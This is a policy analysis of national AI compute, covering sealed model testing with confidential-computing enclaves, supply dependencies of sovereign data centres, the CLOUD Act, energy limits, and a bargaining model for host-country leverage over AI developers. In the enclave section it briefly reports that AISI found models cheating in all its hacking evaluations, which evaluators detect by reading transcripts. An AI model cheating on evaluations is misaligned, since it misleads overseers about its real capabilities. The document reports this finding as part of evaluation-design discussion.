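The NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for the laboratories, presented the installation of o3 on Venado as a way to speed up national security research, not mainly as a way to test the model. The work included guardrails against biological threats, and Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing the reasoning of an older model, o1. But OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, four months before the announcement, so this was not a pre-deployment test.

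Venado shows that a leading developer will put closed weights on a government machine under the right conditions, which in this case included a classified network and a host that was the developer's own government. A British facility could build a similar network, but it would still need OpenAI's agreement and, as the June 2026 export controls showed, in practice the US government's too.

In 2025 Google began selling Gemini, its closed model, for use on customers' own premises, including on machines with no internet connection. Google and Nvidia promoted a version that uses features of Nvidia's chips to hide the weights from the customer and the customer's data from everyone else.

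### Testing a sealed model with sealed questions

Those features are a form of confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted while a program is using it. Companies routinely encrypt stored files and internet traffic, but a normal computer has to decrypt data in its memory before working on it, so whoever runs the computer can read it. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts data only inside a protected area, often called an enclave, that the machine's operator cannot read.

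A developer and a government could use an enclave to run a test without showing each other their secrets:

1. Both sides inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The developer encrypts its weights and the government encrypts its questions. Each keeps its own key.
3. The chip loads the program into the enclave and issues a signed statement that identifies the chip and the exact software. This step is called attestation.
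4. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's records. If the program is the one they approved, each sends its key to the enclave.
5. The chip decrypts the weights and questions, runs the test, and releases only what both sides agreed to release.

If the program released only a score at the last step, neither side would learn much about the other's material, but a score can mislead. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and an evaluator usually has to read a transcript to spot cheating. The program could send encrypted transcripts to the government alone. White-box tests are harder to arrange, because detailed records of a model's internal activity can reveal something about its weights. The two sides might agree on a few probes in advance and release only the results of those probes, but then the evaluator could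 not follow up on unexpected findings.

Hacking tests are harder to secure because the enclave cannot be completely closed. The sealed model has to send commands to a simulated network and read the replies. The evaluator would need to seal the simulated network too, or accept that whoever runs it could see the test.

Hurel and colleagues list enclaves among the controls developers should provide against weight theft. Anthropic and Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, published a design for running models in enclaves in June 2025. The design and Google's product show that the basic approach is practical for protecting a model and its users' data. Neither demonstrates the harder case, in which a government runs secret, many-hour agent tests on an unreleased frontier model.

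Both sides would also have to trust the chip maker. The signature in step 3 relies on a secret key inside the chip, so anyone who obtained such a key could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave. A design flaw or a malicious update to the chip's built-in software could have the same effect, and someone with physical access to the machine may have other ways to break into it. The main suppliers (Nvidia, AMD and Intel) are American, so a British evaluator that used their chips to hide its tests from an American developer would still depend on another American company.

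If the technology works as intended, it also weakens one argument for national compute. A chip that hides data from the machine's operator does so in a commercial data centre as well as in a government one, so AISI could send test questions to the developer's own machines without the developer seeing them. The developer could still refuse to run the test.

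## How far a national data centre depends on other countries

A supercomputer that a country owns and runs still contains many foreign parts. One example is Helios, which a computing centre at the AGH University of Krakow in Poland operates for Polish researchers. It resembles a smaller Isambard-AI. It has 440 of the same Grace Hopper chips and 24 H100s, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Nvidia supplied the AI chips, AMD other processors, and HPE the assembled system and its network; all three companies are American.

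### What Helios needs

The table lists what Helios needs to keep running and to grow. The timings and substitutes are rough judgements, except the cost of Huawei chips, which comes from the estimates for Chinese sites below.

| Need | Who could interrupt it | How soon the loss would matter | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and fabrication | Nvidia, AMD, or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their most advanced chips | At the next upgrade | Huawei chips, at more than twice the cost and power, if any were for sale |
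| Export licences | The US government | At the next upgrade or major repair | Chips already in Europe, or rented capacity |
| Networking | HPE | When a switch fails and spares run out | Another company's network, after months of rebuilding |
| Software and updates | Nvidia and HPE | Over weeks or months, as security flaws go unpatched | The installed versions, with the machine kept offline |
| Operator | Polish institutions | At once | Another Polish team, after training |
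| Electricity | The grid operator, or a fuel shortage | At once, or when backup power runs out | Generators, at a higher price |
| Cooling | A local breakdown, or a foreign maker of pumps | Within minutes of a breakdown | Fewer chips in use until the repair |
| Spare parts | Nvidia and HPE | Gradually, over years | Parts from idle sections of the machine |

Most foreign suppliers could delay repairs and upgrades but could not stop the machine. The US government has the most power before a chip is delivered, because it can refuse a licence for the next shipment but cannot easily take back chips already running in Kraków. In January 2026, for example, it began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reports that the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States and that the exporter must show that the sale does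 not disadvantage American buyers.

A data centre that could not replace failed AI chips would lose capacity slowly. If 10% of chips failed each year, Helios would lose about 23 of its 464 chips in six months, and Isambard-AI about 270 of its 5,400. Failure of a network switch or coolant pump is a bigger worry, because it can idle many working chips. A country can reduce that risk by buying spares in advance.

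Installed software also keeps working. Much of what AI researchers use, such as the Linux operating system and the PyTorch toolkit, is open source, so no company can withdraw it. Nvidia's software is not open source, but an installed copy will normally keep running. Losing updates would mainly weaken security. Operators could keep an unpatched machine offline, but outside researchers would then find it much harder to use.

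The dependency is more urgent when a foreign company operates the data centre. Abu Dhabi's government has a "sovereign AI cloud" with more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips, and CNAS lists Oracle, an American company, as its provider and operator. The chips are in Abu Dhabi, but if the US government ordered Oracle to suspend the service, Abu Dhabi's government could lose access to them the same day. In Kraków, by contrast, employees of a Polish university hold the administrator passwords.

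### What the CNAS index counts

CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects has the broadest evidence on how common these dependencies are. It covers projects outside the United States and China that have material government support and an explicit national purpose. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which sets out the method, also requires a public contribution of at least $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and datasets, where the budget is disclosed. Computing infrastructure must be in the country or region it serves, and all projects must have begun, or received new AI investment, after 1 December 2022.

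The first edition of the index, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's creators. By the end of June, the index listed 184 projects in 67 countries. About 59% of those projects involve infrastructure.

Benzinga's *Nvidia Powers 52% Of Sovereign AI Projects* (2026) took its headline from the best-known finding of the first edition. In the August update, Nvidia's share of infrastructure projects had fallen to 45%. The true share could be well above that, because many new projects have no announced chip supplier, and roughly half of those added since January have no disclosed foreign partner. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that governments are moving away from Nvidia.

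More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. CNAS counts as a partner any company whose technology is critical to a project, even if it only sold the hardware.

These percentages give every project equal weight. A $4.2 million research cluster at the University of Cape Town counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud, so the index cannot show the American share of sovereign computing capacity. It also treats a supplier that delivered its chips two years ago much like a company that runs the service every day, although the company running the service could do far more damage by leaving.

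CNAS concludes that it is hard to envision any sovereign compute project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. For example, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 language model from scratch, partly to reduce reliance on foreign models, but the training used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days.

Fear of being cut off by other countries is one reason for sovereign AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about 40% of sovereign model projects now train their models from scratch, though all the resulting models lag far behind the frontier.

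### What independence costs China

Horinger, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, is about as free of American suppliers as a large AI data centre can currently be. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it can do as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling equipment in satellite images, works out how much power the chips could draw, and then estimates how many chips Huawei could have installed.

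The table compares Horinger with the world's largest site (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*) and with a Chinese site that is bigger than Horinger and also uses Huawei chips (Epoch AI, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*). The last two columns divide power and cost by capacity.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Capital cost | Power per H100-equivalent | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
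| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | 2.1 kW | $79,000 |
| Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | $8.4 billion | 1.8 kW | $68,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | 0.85 kW | $32,000 |

The Chinese sites Bayin Ulanqab and Horinger have about 11% and 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. They need between 2.1 and 2.5 times as much money and electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing. That is a fair first estimate of what it costs to replace Nvidia's latest chips with Huawei's, but it leaves out the work of adapting software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

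China can provide the electricity but not enough chips. The worst shortage is of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chips also depend on other countries. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes how the Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, relied on silicon from TSMC and on foreign manufacturing tools and materials. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, projects that American-designed chips will provide about 65% of the AI compute available to China in 2027, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

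A smaller country could not easily copy even this partial independence, because it has no company like Huawei. If Poland bought Huawei's Ascend chips, it would depend on a Chinese company instead of an American one. It would need about 610 Ascend 910Cs to match Helios, since Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts each one at 76% of an H100. Huawei would also have to be willing to export them while its Chinese customers were short of chips.

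### Who can demand the data

The US CLOUD Act creates a different kind of dependence, because an operator can hand over a copy of the data while the machine keeps running normally. The law grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. In its *United States v Microsoft Corporation Petition*, the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court whether a provider must obey a warrant for data it has chosen to keep abroad. Congress passed the Act in 2018, before the Court had ruled, and required providers to comply with such warrants.

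The Act applies to companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services and are subject to American jurisdiction. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, they must preserve or disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Moving files from Virginia to Frankfurt therefore does not remove this obligation if the same American company can still retrieve them.

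*Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper by the law firm CMS, explains that US investigators need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain data under the Act. A warrant requires probable cause that the material will contain evidence of a crime, and it cannot authorise indiscriminate collection. A criminal investigation could still reach AISI's data, because Amazon's cloud hosts its research platform. An American prosecutor looking into AISI's July 2026 incident, for example, might seek the transcripts from Amazon.

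Amazon's cloud company, AWS, states in *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* that it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020. This record is reassuring about ordinary practice, but it does not bind the company or the courts in future.

The second reply is stronger. AWS can hand over readable data only if it is technically able to read it, so customers can protect themselves by encrypting their files and keeping the keys. That protects stored files, but protecting data while a computer processes it also requires confidential computing.

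Microsoft executives told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that they could not guarantee that American agencies would never obtain French citizens' data from European data centres, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports that none of the seven large cloud providers graded in a buyer's guide had a solution to the CLOUD Act.

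A local operator makes it harder for American investigators to obtain users' files. AGH University is not an American cloud company, and selling it the hardware does not by itself give HPE control of the files, so the investigators would usually have to ask the Polish authorities for help. The exception would be any data that HPE's engineers copied during remote repairs. The university can limit such copying by supervising the engineers' access.

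Keeping data private does not guarantee that the service will continue. An order to stop serving a foreign customer would come under other laws, such as sanctions or export controls. AWS says its European Sovereign Cloud, which European residents run from within the EU, could operate indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the company. But customers have asked what would stop the American parent from disabling it through licences, updates or control software, and InfoQ's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) reports that AWS has not answered. The technical separation might keep the service running if a cable broke, but it is harder to be sure that it would do so if the owner ordered a shutdown.

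### Electricity, cooling and damage

Electricity prices matter much more to companies building giant campuses than to an evaluator. Running constantly at 5 megawatts, Isambard-AI would use about 44 million kilowatt-hours a year. Edison's *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America’s Stargate* gives an Inner Mongolian price of 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, at which that electricity would cost $2.4 million. Each extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $4.4 million a year for Isambard-AI, but nearly $900 million for a one-gigawatt campus.

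Getting a grid connection for a new data centre may be harder than paying for its electricity. Cruzes (2026) points out in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that grids and substations take much longer to expand than computing capacity. Developers who try to avoid this wait by generating their own power face another wait for gas turbines. Shortages have pushed some delivery estimates to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*.

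The same article describes a Chinese developer's alternative, the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia. Its two wind farms have a combined capacity of 420 megawatts. Turbines there average 35% to 40% of capacity, so the farms would produce 147 to 168 megawatts on average, or 61% to 70% of what the first two phases need. Batteries can cover gaps of about four hours, so even a developer with its own wind farms needs another source of power for longer calms.

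Cooling can tie a data centre to scarce local resources. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips in the United Arab Emirates. Evaporative cooling would use 34.3 million litres of water a year, and immersing the chips in liquid coolant would reduce that to about 0.6 million. In Bangladesh, the problems are an unreliable grid and floods that cover more than a fifth of the country in an average year.

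An evaluator with modest needs can prepare for most power failures. The 12 chips that would run a trillion-parameter model need about 11 kilowatts, based on Isambard-AI's average of about 0.9 kilowatts per chip, and a small generator can supply that. Storage and cooling would also have to keep running, which would raise the total somewhat.

Physical damage is harder to plan for. A fire, flood or attack could destroy a machine that would take months or years to replace, and national programmes tend to keep their capacity in very few buildings. The UK's two AIRR machines are in different cities, so one accident would probably not destroy both. But Dawn is much smaller than Isambard-AI, and its original chips came from Intel, so researchers could not quickly move all their software written for Nvidia chips there. Commercial data centres spread the risk better because customers can keep copies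 in several places. Inference is fairly easy to move between sites, but large training runs are harder to move because thousands of chips have to work in step.

### Working through a six-month dispute

CNAS argues that a national data centre only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. Tanner and colleagues similarly call complete independence infeasible for almost any country. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which governments diversify suppliers and rely on alliances. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would benefit if governments took that advice, and all three are donors to both of the think tanks behind the paper. But other research also supports the basic point. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) find that China dominates critical raw materials while the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips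 and cloud services, so even the largest powers need something from the other side.

The opposing argument is that a company can close a cloud account in minutes, whereas a refusal to sell more chips might not affect a working supercomputer for years. Both arguments are right, and which matters more depends on how long a dispute lasts.

If American companies stopped supplying AISI with models, cloud services, chips and technical support for six months, AISI would lose the closed models on the first day. Isambard-AI would very probably keep running, with perhaps 5% fewer chips by the end. Such a cutoff would be far worse than anything that happened in 2026, when the June directive and the September restrictions affected only access to models.

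AISI could also lose much of the software and data it uses with the supercomputer, since it relies on Amazon's cloud and has used an OpenAI model as a grader. Without its tasks, sandboxes and past transcripts, it would have thousands of AI chips but no quick way to run its usual tests on them. AISI could prepare for this cheaply by keeping up-to-date copies of these on ordinary British servers, storing the weights of the leading open models, and checking that one of those models can do the grading.

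The servers would need an operator that the dispute could not affect. Chatham House describes three tiers in the UK's plans for compute: capacity that the public sector owns or has been allocated, private capacity in Britain, and capacity abroad through foreign partners. Private capacity in Britain could fail as quickly as capacity abroad if an American company ran the data centre.

With those preparations, AISI could continue its work on open-weight models, including fine-tuning and experiments with planted flaws, and keep downloading new models, many of them Chinese. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, the models AISI was testing at the end of the dispute would be roughly as good at hacking as closed models were when the dispute began.

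Hardware already in hand therefore helps an evaluator that has to keep working for six months, provided that the tools around it are also under local control. It helps less in a longer dispute. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued for two years, the size of a machine that could not expand would fall, relative to the largest site, to about a tenth of what it is now, even if none of its chips failed.

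## Whether data centres give a country leverage over AI developers

A country that hosts a developer's machines could also use them in negotiations, however many foreign parts they contain. Its government might want any of four things from the developer:

- **Investment:** the developer or its partners spend money in the country.
- **Guaranteed service:** the country's people and public bodies can rely on using the developer's models.
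- **Early access:** the country's evaluators can test a model before its release.
- **Influence over design:** the government has a say in how the developer trains its models or which safeguards it adds.

A country that gets one of these does not necessarily get the others.

### A simple bargaining model

A host government might threaten to withdraw data centre capacity unless a developer meets a demand. The developer could ignore the threat if it would soon find other machines while the host's sat idle. The host has leverage only when the developer cannot soon move elsewhere and the withdrawal would harm the developer more than it would harm the host.

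In the simplest version, the developer loses the income from the machines, less the rent it no longer pays, until it finds a replacement. The host loses the rent until it finds another tenant. With income and rent both measured per gigawatt per month:

developer's loss = capacity × (income − rent) × months to replace the capacity

host's loss = capacity × rent × months to find a new tenant

The host country's and the developer's potential losses both depend on capacity, so a bigger data centre increases them equally. Size gives the host more leverage mainly because a large block of capacity takes the developer longer to replace.

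The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical developer with 2 gigawatts of capacity, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The rent is an estimate from figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. The 2025 budget and capacity imply a rent of a little over $1 billion per gigawatt per month, which is rounded down in the table. The other inputs are assumptions that the machines earn the developer twice their rent and that the host always needs six months to find a new tenant.

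| Host's share of the developer's capacity | Capacity | Rent per month | Months to replace it | Developer's loss | Host's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 MW | $20 million | 1 | $20 million | $120 million |
| 10% | 200 MW | $200 million | 6 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 30% | 600 MW | $600 million | 18 | $10.8 billion | $3.6 billion |

The host with 1% would lose six times as much as the developer, so its threat would not be credible. The host with 10% would lose as much as the developer. The host with 30% has leverage, because the developer would lose three times as much as the host.

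Under these assumptions, the result depends entirely on whether the host or the developer would find a new partner sooner. The largest host would lose its advantage if the developer could replace 600 megawatts in six months, or if other tenants, having seen the cutoff, stayed away for 18 months.

A country that hosts 10% of a developer's compute probably has less leverage than the table suggests. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, so it could absorb a 10% loss by postponing experiments. A 30% loss would be harder to absorb without turning customers away.

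Even a host country that can make a strong threat can win only concessions that would harm the developer less than losing the machines. Letting an evaluator test a model early does a developer little harm. Retraining the model to suit a foreign government could be very expensive, and defying the developer's own government could also do it serious harm.

The model also treats the government and the data centre's owner as one party. If a private company owns the building, carrying out the threat costs the company its rent and the government only some tax. The government can then carry out the threat more easily, but doing so gives other investors a reason to build elsewhere.

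### How easily developers find other machines

The leading developers are used to moving between hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). They also rent from rivals. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX's AI division.

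OpenAI can also sign contracts quickly. In April 2026 it said it had contracted 3 gigawatts of American capacity in 90 days, more than all the capacity it had at the end of 2025, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports. But a contract for an unbuilt data centre can't immediately replace one that shuts down, so this is better evidence that OpenAI could replace lost capacity over the next few years than over the next few months.

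A developer that needed to replace lost compute immediately would have to outbid somebody else for machines that are already running, of which there are plenty. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five American developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Epoch AI also thinks the top developers may take a much larger share in future, which would leave less compute for them to switch to.

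A host country's share of a developer's computing capacity also shrinks as the developer expands elsewhere. A 200-megawatt data centre is a tenth of a 2-gigawatt fleet, but it would be only 0.7% of the 30 gigawatts that OpenAI plans to have by 2030, according to Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. To keep its share, the host would have to expand its capacity fifteenfold and import more chips at every stage.

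At 5 megawatts, Isambard-AI is far too small for this kind of bargaining, even if a developer rented the whole machine. Colossus 2 has an estimated 946 megawatts, 189 times as much. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), such estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which hardly affects a gap this large. In 2025 OpenAI added an average of 3.6 megawatts a day, equivalent to another Isambard-AI about every day and a half.

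### Electricity and the case for leverage

The best argument for leverage rests on a shortage of electricity. If a developer has money and chips but lacks the electricity to run them, a country with spare power can offer something no other host can quickly match. In the bargaining model, this increases the time the developer needs to replace the capacity.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that energy may give middle powers more potential leverage than any other ingredient of a national AI industry. Middle powers are countries with some influence in AI, but far less than the United States or China. Chatham House considers it plausible that by 2030 energy will be the main limit on AI, even for the two superpowers. Countries with cheap fuel, such as the Gulf states, have an advantage, as do those with cool climates, such as Canada, Sweden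 and Finland.

Recent evidence supports the premise. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are queued for grid connections in the United States, and new AI campuses can wait years for power (The National, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). In August, a problem with the local utility delayed an OpenAI project in Georgia that would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*).

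The United Arab Emirates (UAE), by contrast, is building a solar and battery project to deliver a steady gigawatt from 2027, and a gas plant of the same size for data centres. State-backed companies there plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, which competitors find hard to copy. The National considers this coordination more important than the energy itself.

Chatham House also recommends that countries specialise. A country would audit its industries, choose one or two where it could become indispensable, and use them to bargain with AI companies for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. Chatham House advises governments to use assets such as energy as leverage when they align themselves with a superpower. This timing makes sense because a government that has not yet signed an agreement can set conditions without breaking a contract or leaving its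 own data centre empty.

The Tony Blair Institute makes the broader claim that early and decisive investment in AI infrastructure can help secure geopolitical influence. It expects fewer than five countries to have the money, compute and power to train and deploy the most advanced models by 2030. Its examples of success are the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It advises Britain to stay out of the race to train frontier models and to build enough infrastructure to use AI widely. Britain's industrial electricity costs four times as much as America's, and a grid connection can take a decade. The institute's paper therefore makes a better case that data centres give leverage to the Gulf states than that they give it to Britain.

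British officials who say that investment in hardware will earn the country a seat at the table may be thinking of cooperation rather than threats. Companies and allied governments might consult a country more often if it contributes machines and people who know how to use them. This is plausible but hard to test, because AISI's expertise could lead them to consult Britain even without a large data centre.

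### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht's 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* argues that most national data-centre programmes are too small and too vague to produce leverage. A country might want to run sensitive services at home, run all its AI at home, train specialised models, or train frontier models, and each goal needs different chips and security. Leicht thinks most middle powers are building for none of these goals in particular.

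Beyond these domestic goals, a country could try to become an "AI oil power" that exports computing. Leicht suggests a rough threshold of 5% of global compute, since a major oil producer in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world output. He thought the UAE might reach 5% to 10% in the best case. The European Union's planned gigafactories and France's projects would together come to about 2%.

He lists four advantages for a country that did reach the threshold. It could earn rent, restrict world supply to raise prices, switch sides in a conflict between the United States and China, or rescue a large economy that had neglected to build its own capacity. The last three give a country power mainly over other governments and the market. None of them obviously gives a host country a say in how OpenAI trains its next model.

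Leicht also doubts that a host country could use its leverage freely. Its chips wear out and become outdated, so it needs new ones from the United States or China. If it put too much pressure on its customers, it could lose both the customers and its next shipment of chips. The supplier is therefore in a stronger position than the host.

A reader objected that renting out compute might be good business, whether or not it counts as national strategy. Leicht replied that most middle powers would have to compete with hosts that build at larger scale or have cheaper energy and fewer rules. He accepted that data centres would at least give a country some part in AI-driven growth. Whoever is right about profits, a host that depends on income from AI developers has a strong reason not to cut off their access to compute.

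Leicht's own essay offers a better reply for those who think data centres give a country leverage. Nobody can stockpile the output of an AI model, so an interruption hurts at once, and a country might need a smaller share of the market than an oil producer does to have leverage. Leicht also agrees with Chatham House that some energy-rich states can get chips running when Western countries cannot. They mainly disagree about how many other countries could find something comparable to offer.

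### The Gulf agreements

The UAE is the best test of the argument, because it has energy, money and a government that can build quickly. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi with a capacity of up to 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt project costing about $30 billion. G42, an Emirati company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

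To get Nvidia's chips, the UAE accepted Washington's conditions that it cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The US government approved the export of thousands of chips in November 2025, and the first batch had arrived by May 2026. In *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*, Ata reports that the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, also described strict safeguards for the technology under joint oversight with the United States.

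In the same speech, Al Otaiba said of American technology, "We are not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). This probably reassured Washington, but he was also telling the UAE's supplier that the country had given up looking for alternatives.

Delivered capacity is well below the planned total. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts, 4% of that total, were still due by the end of the year, and The National reported that progress on the first phase was unclear. In Leicht's best case, the UAE would reach about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026, but at Colossus 2's efficiency, 200 megawatts would provide only about 235,000.

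War has made the rest of the plan harder to carry out. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Sources told Reuters that the UAE would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites, some of them underground, and add air defences, though G42 said work was progressing as planned. The danger raises costs and also weakens the UAE's bargaining position, because a sensible tenant will keep spare capacity elsewhere and could then leave more easily.

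Saudi Arabia is building data centres through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. By September 2026 Humain was running a cloud service on Nvidia chips for Saudi government bodies and companies, and was also using AMD chips. Adobe had agreed to become the first global software company to move AI work onto Humain's machines.

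In October Humain expanded its Nvidia deal to as much as 84 megawatts. Of this, 14 megawatts should arrive by the end of 2026 and 70 from mid-2027, including 50 for an unnamed American client. The chips still need American export approval, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Humain's finances show how dependent a host can be on its tenants. It aims to have 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, while relying less on its shareholders' money. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that it plans to sign customers before it builds, then use their contracts to attract financing. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 megawatts at a Red Sea site. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*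 (2026) reports that Humain signed the deals in November. A company that borrows against its tenants' contracts cannot easily threaten to evict them, because doing so would also hurt its lenders.

Both countries have gained something. Chatham House calls the UAE a valued partner that won substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC agreed with G42 and OpenAI to use OpenAI's models to plan oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UAE has this access as a customer, and the reported terms of the Gulf deals give neither government the right to test models before release or to influence how developers train them.

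Britain's AISI received Anthropic's first Mythos model for testing, while the two Gulf states did not, although they had announced far larger AI campuses than any in Britain. This suggests that data centres may not give a country much leverage over AI developers, but the comparison is imperfect because most of the Gulf capacity did not yet exist. The Gulf states also may not have asked for the model, since The Star did not list either among the countries with institutes like AISI.

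### Stargate UK

Britain's experience with OpenAI shows more clearly that investment and access are separate. In September 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced Stargate UK. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reports that OpenAI would "explore" taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000. That wording committed OpenAI to very little. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had apparently not even visited a key site before the announcement.

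OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. In a statement quoted in City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*, it said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The regulation was mainly about copyright. In late March, after protests from musicians and others, the government had backed away from a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission.

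Stargate UK's first 8,000 chips are close to the 1% case in the bargaining model. At Loughton in Essex, another planned British site, 23,040 Nvidia chips were to draw 50 megawatts. At that rate, the 8,000 chips would draw about 17 megawatts, or 0.9% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Around the same time, OpenAI contracted about 170 times those 17 megawatts in the United States in 90 days.

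A developer can also use the prospect of investment to pressure a host country. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, suggested that the pause might be a way to press ministers for clearer support and policy. He also pointed to OpenAI's planned stock-market listing and rising costs, so pressure was probably not the only motive. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable" because Europe had similar copyright problems, and thought energy costs were a more likely reason.

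The Loughton site went badly too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* reported in October that Microsoft, which was to be the main tenant, had ended the contract without giving a reason. Grid officials had warned that the site might not get electricity until the 2030s, years after its planned opening in 2027. The government had already spent political effort on the site before Microsoft left, when an investment minister wrote to the local council urging it to approve the building.

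According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*, the queue for British grid connections contains 315 data-centre projects totalling 73 gigawatts, while peak demand for the whole country is about 45 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never go ahead, but energy is currently a weakness in Britain's bargaining position. Some demand for British sites remains, since Google has reportedly agreed to take capacity at another Nscale site in west London.

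None of this seems to have damaged AISI's relationship with OpenAI. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, it said it would keep its agreement with the government to bring advanced AI into public services and would continue to invest in its London research hub, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. About four months later, with the project still on hold, AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra before its release. The project was also still on hold when AISI later regained wider access.

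### ASML and the Netherlands

The Dutch company ASML gives the Netherlands a much scarcer asset than data-centre space. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chatham House calls ASML's position a geopolitical bargaining chip. A chipmaker would need many years to replace ASML, while an AI developer can often replace a data-centre host in months.

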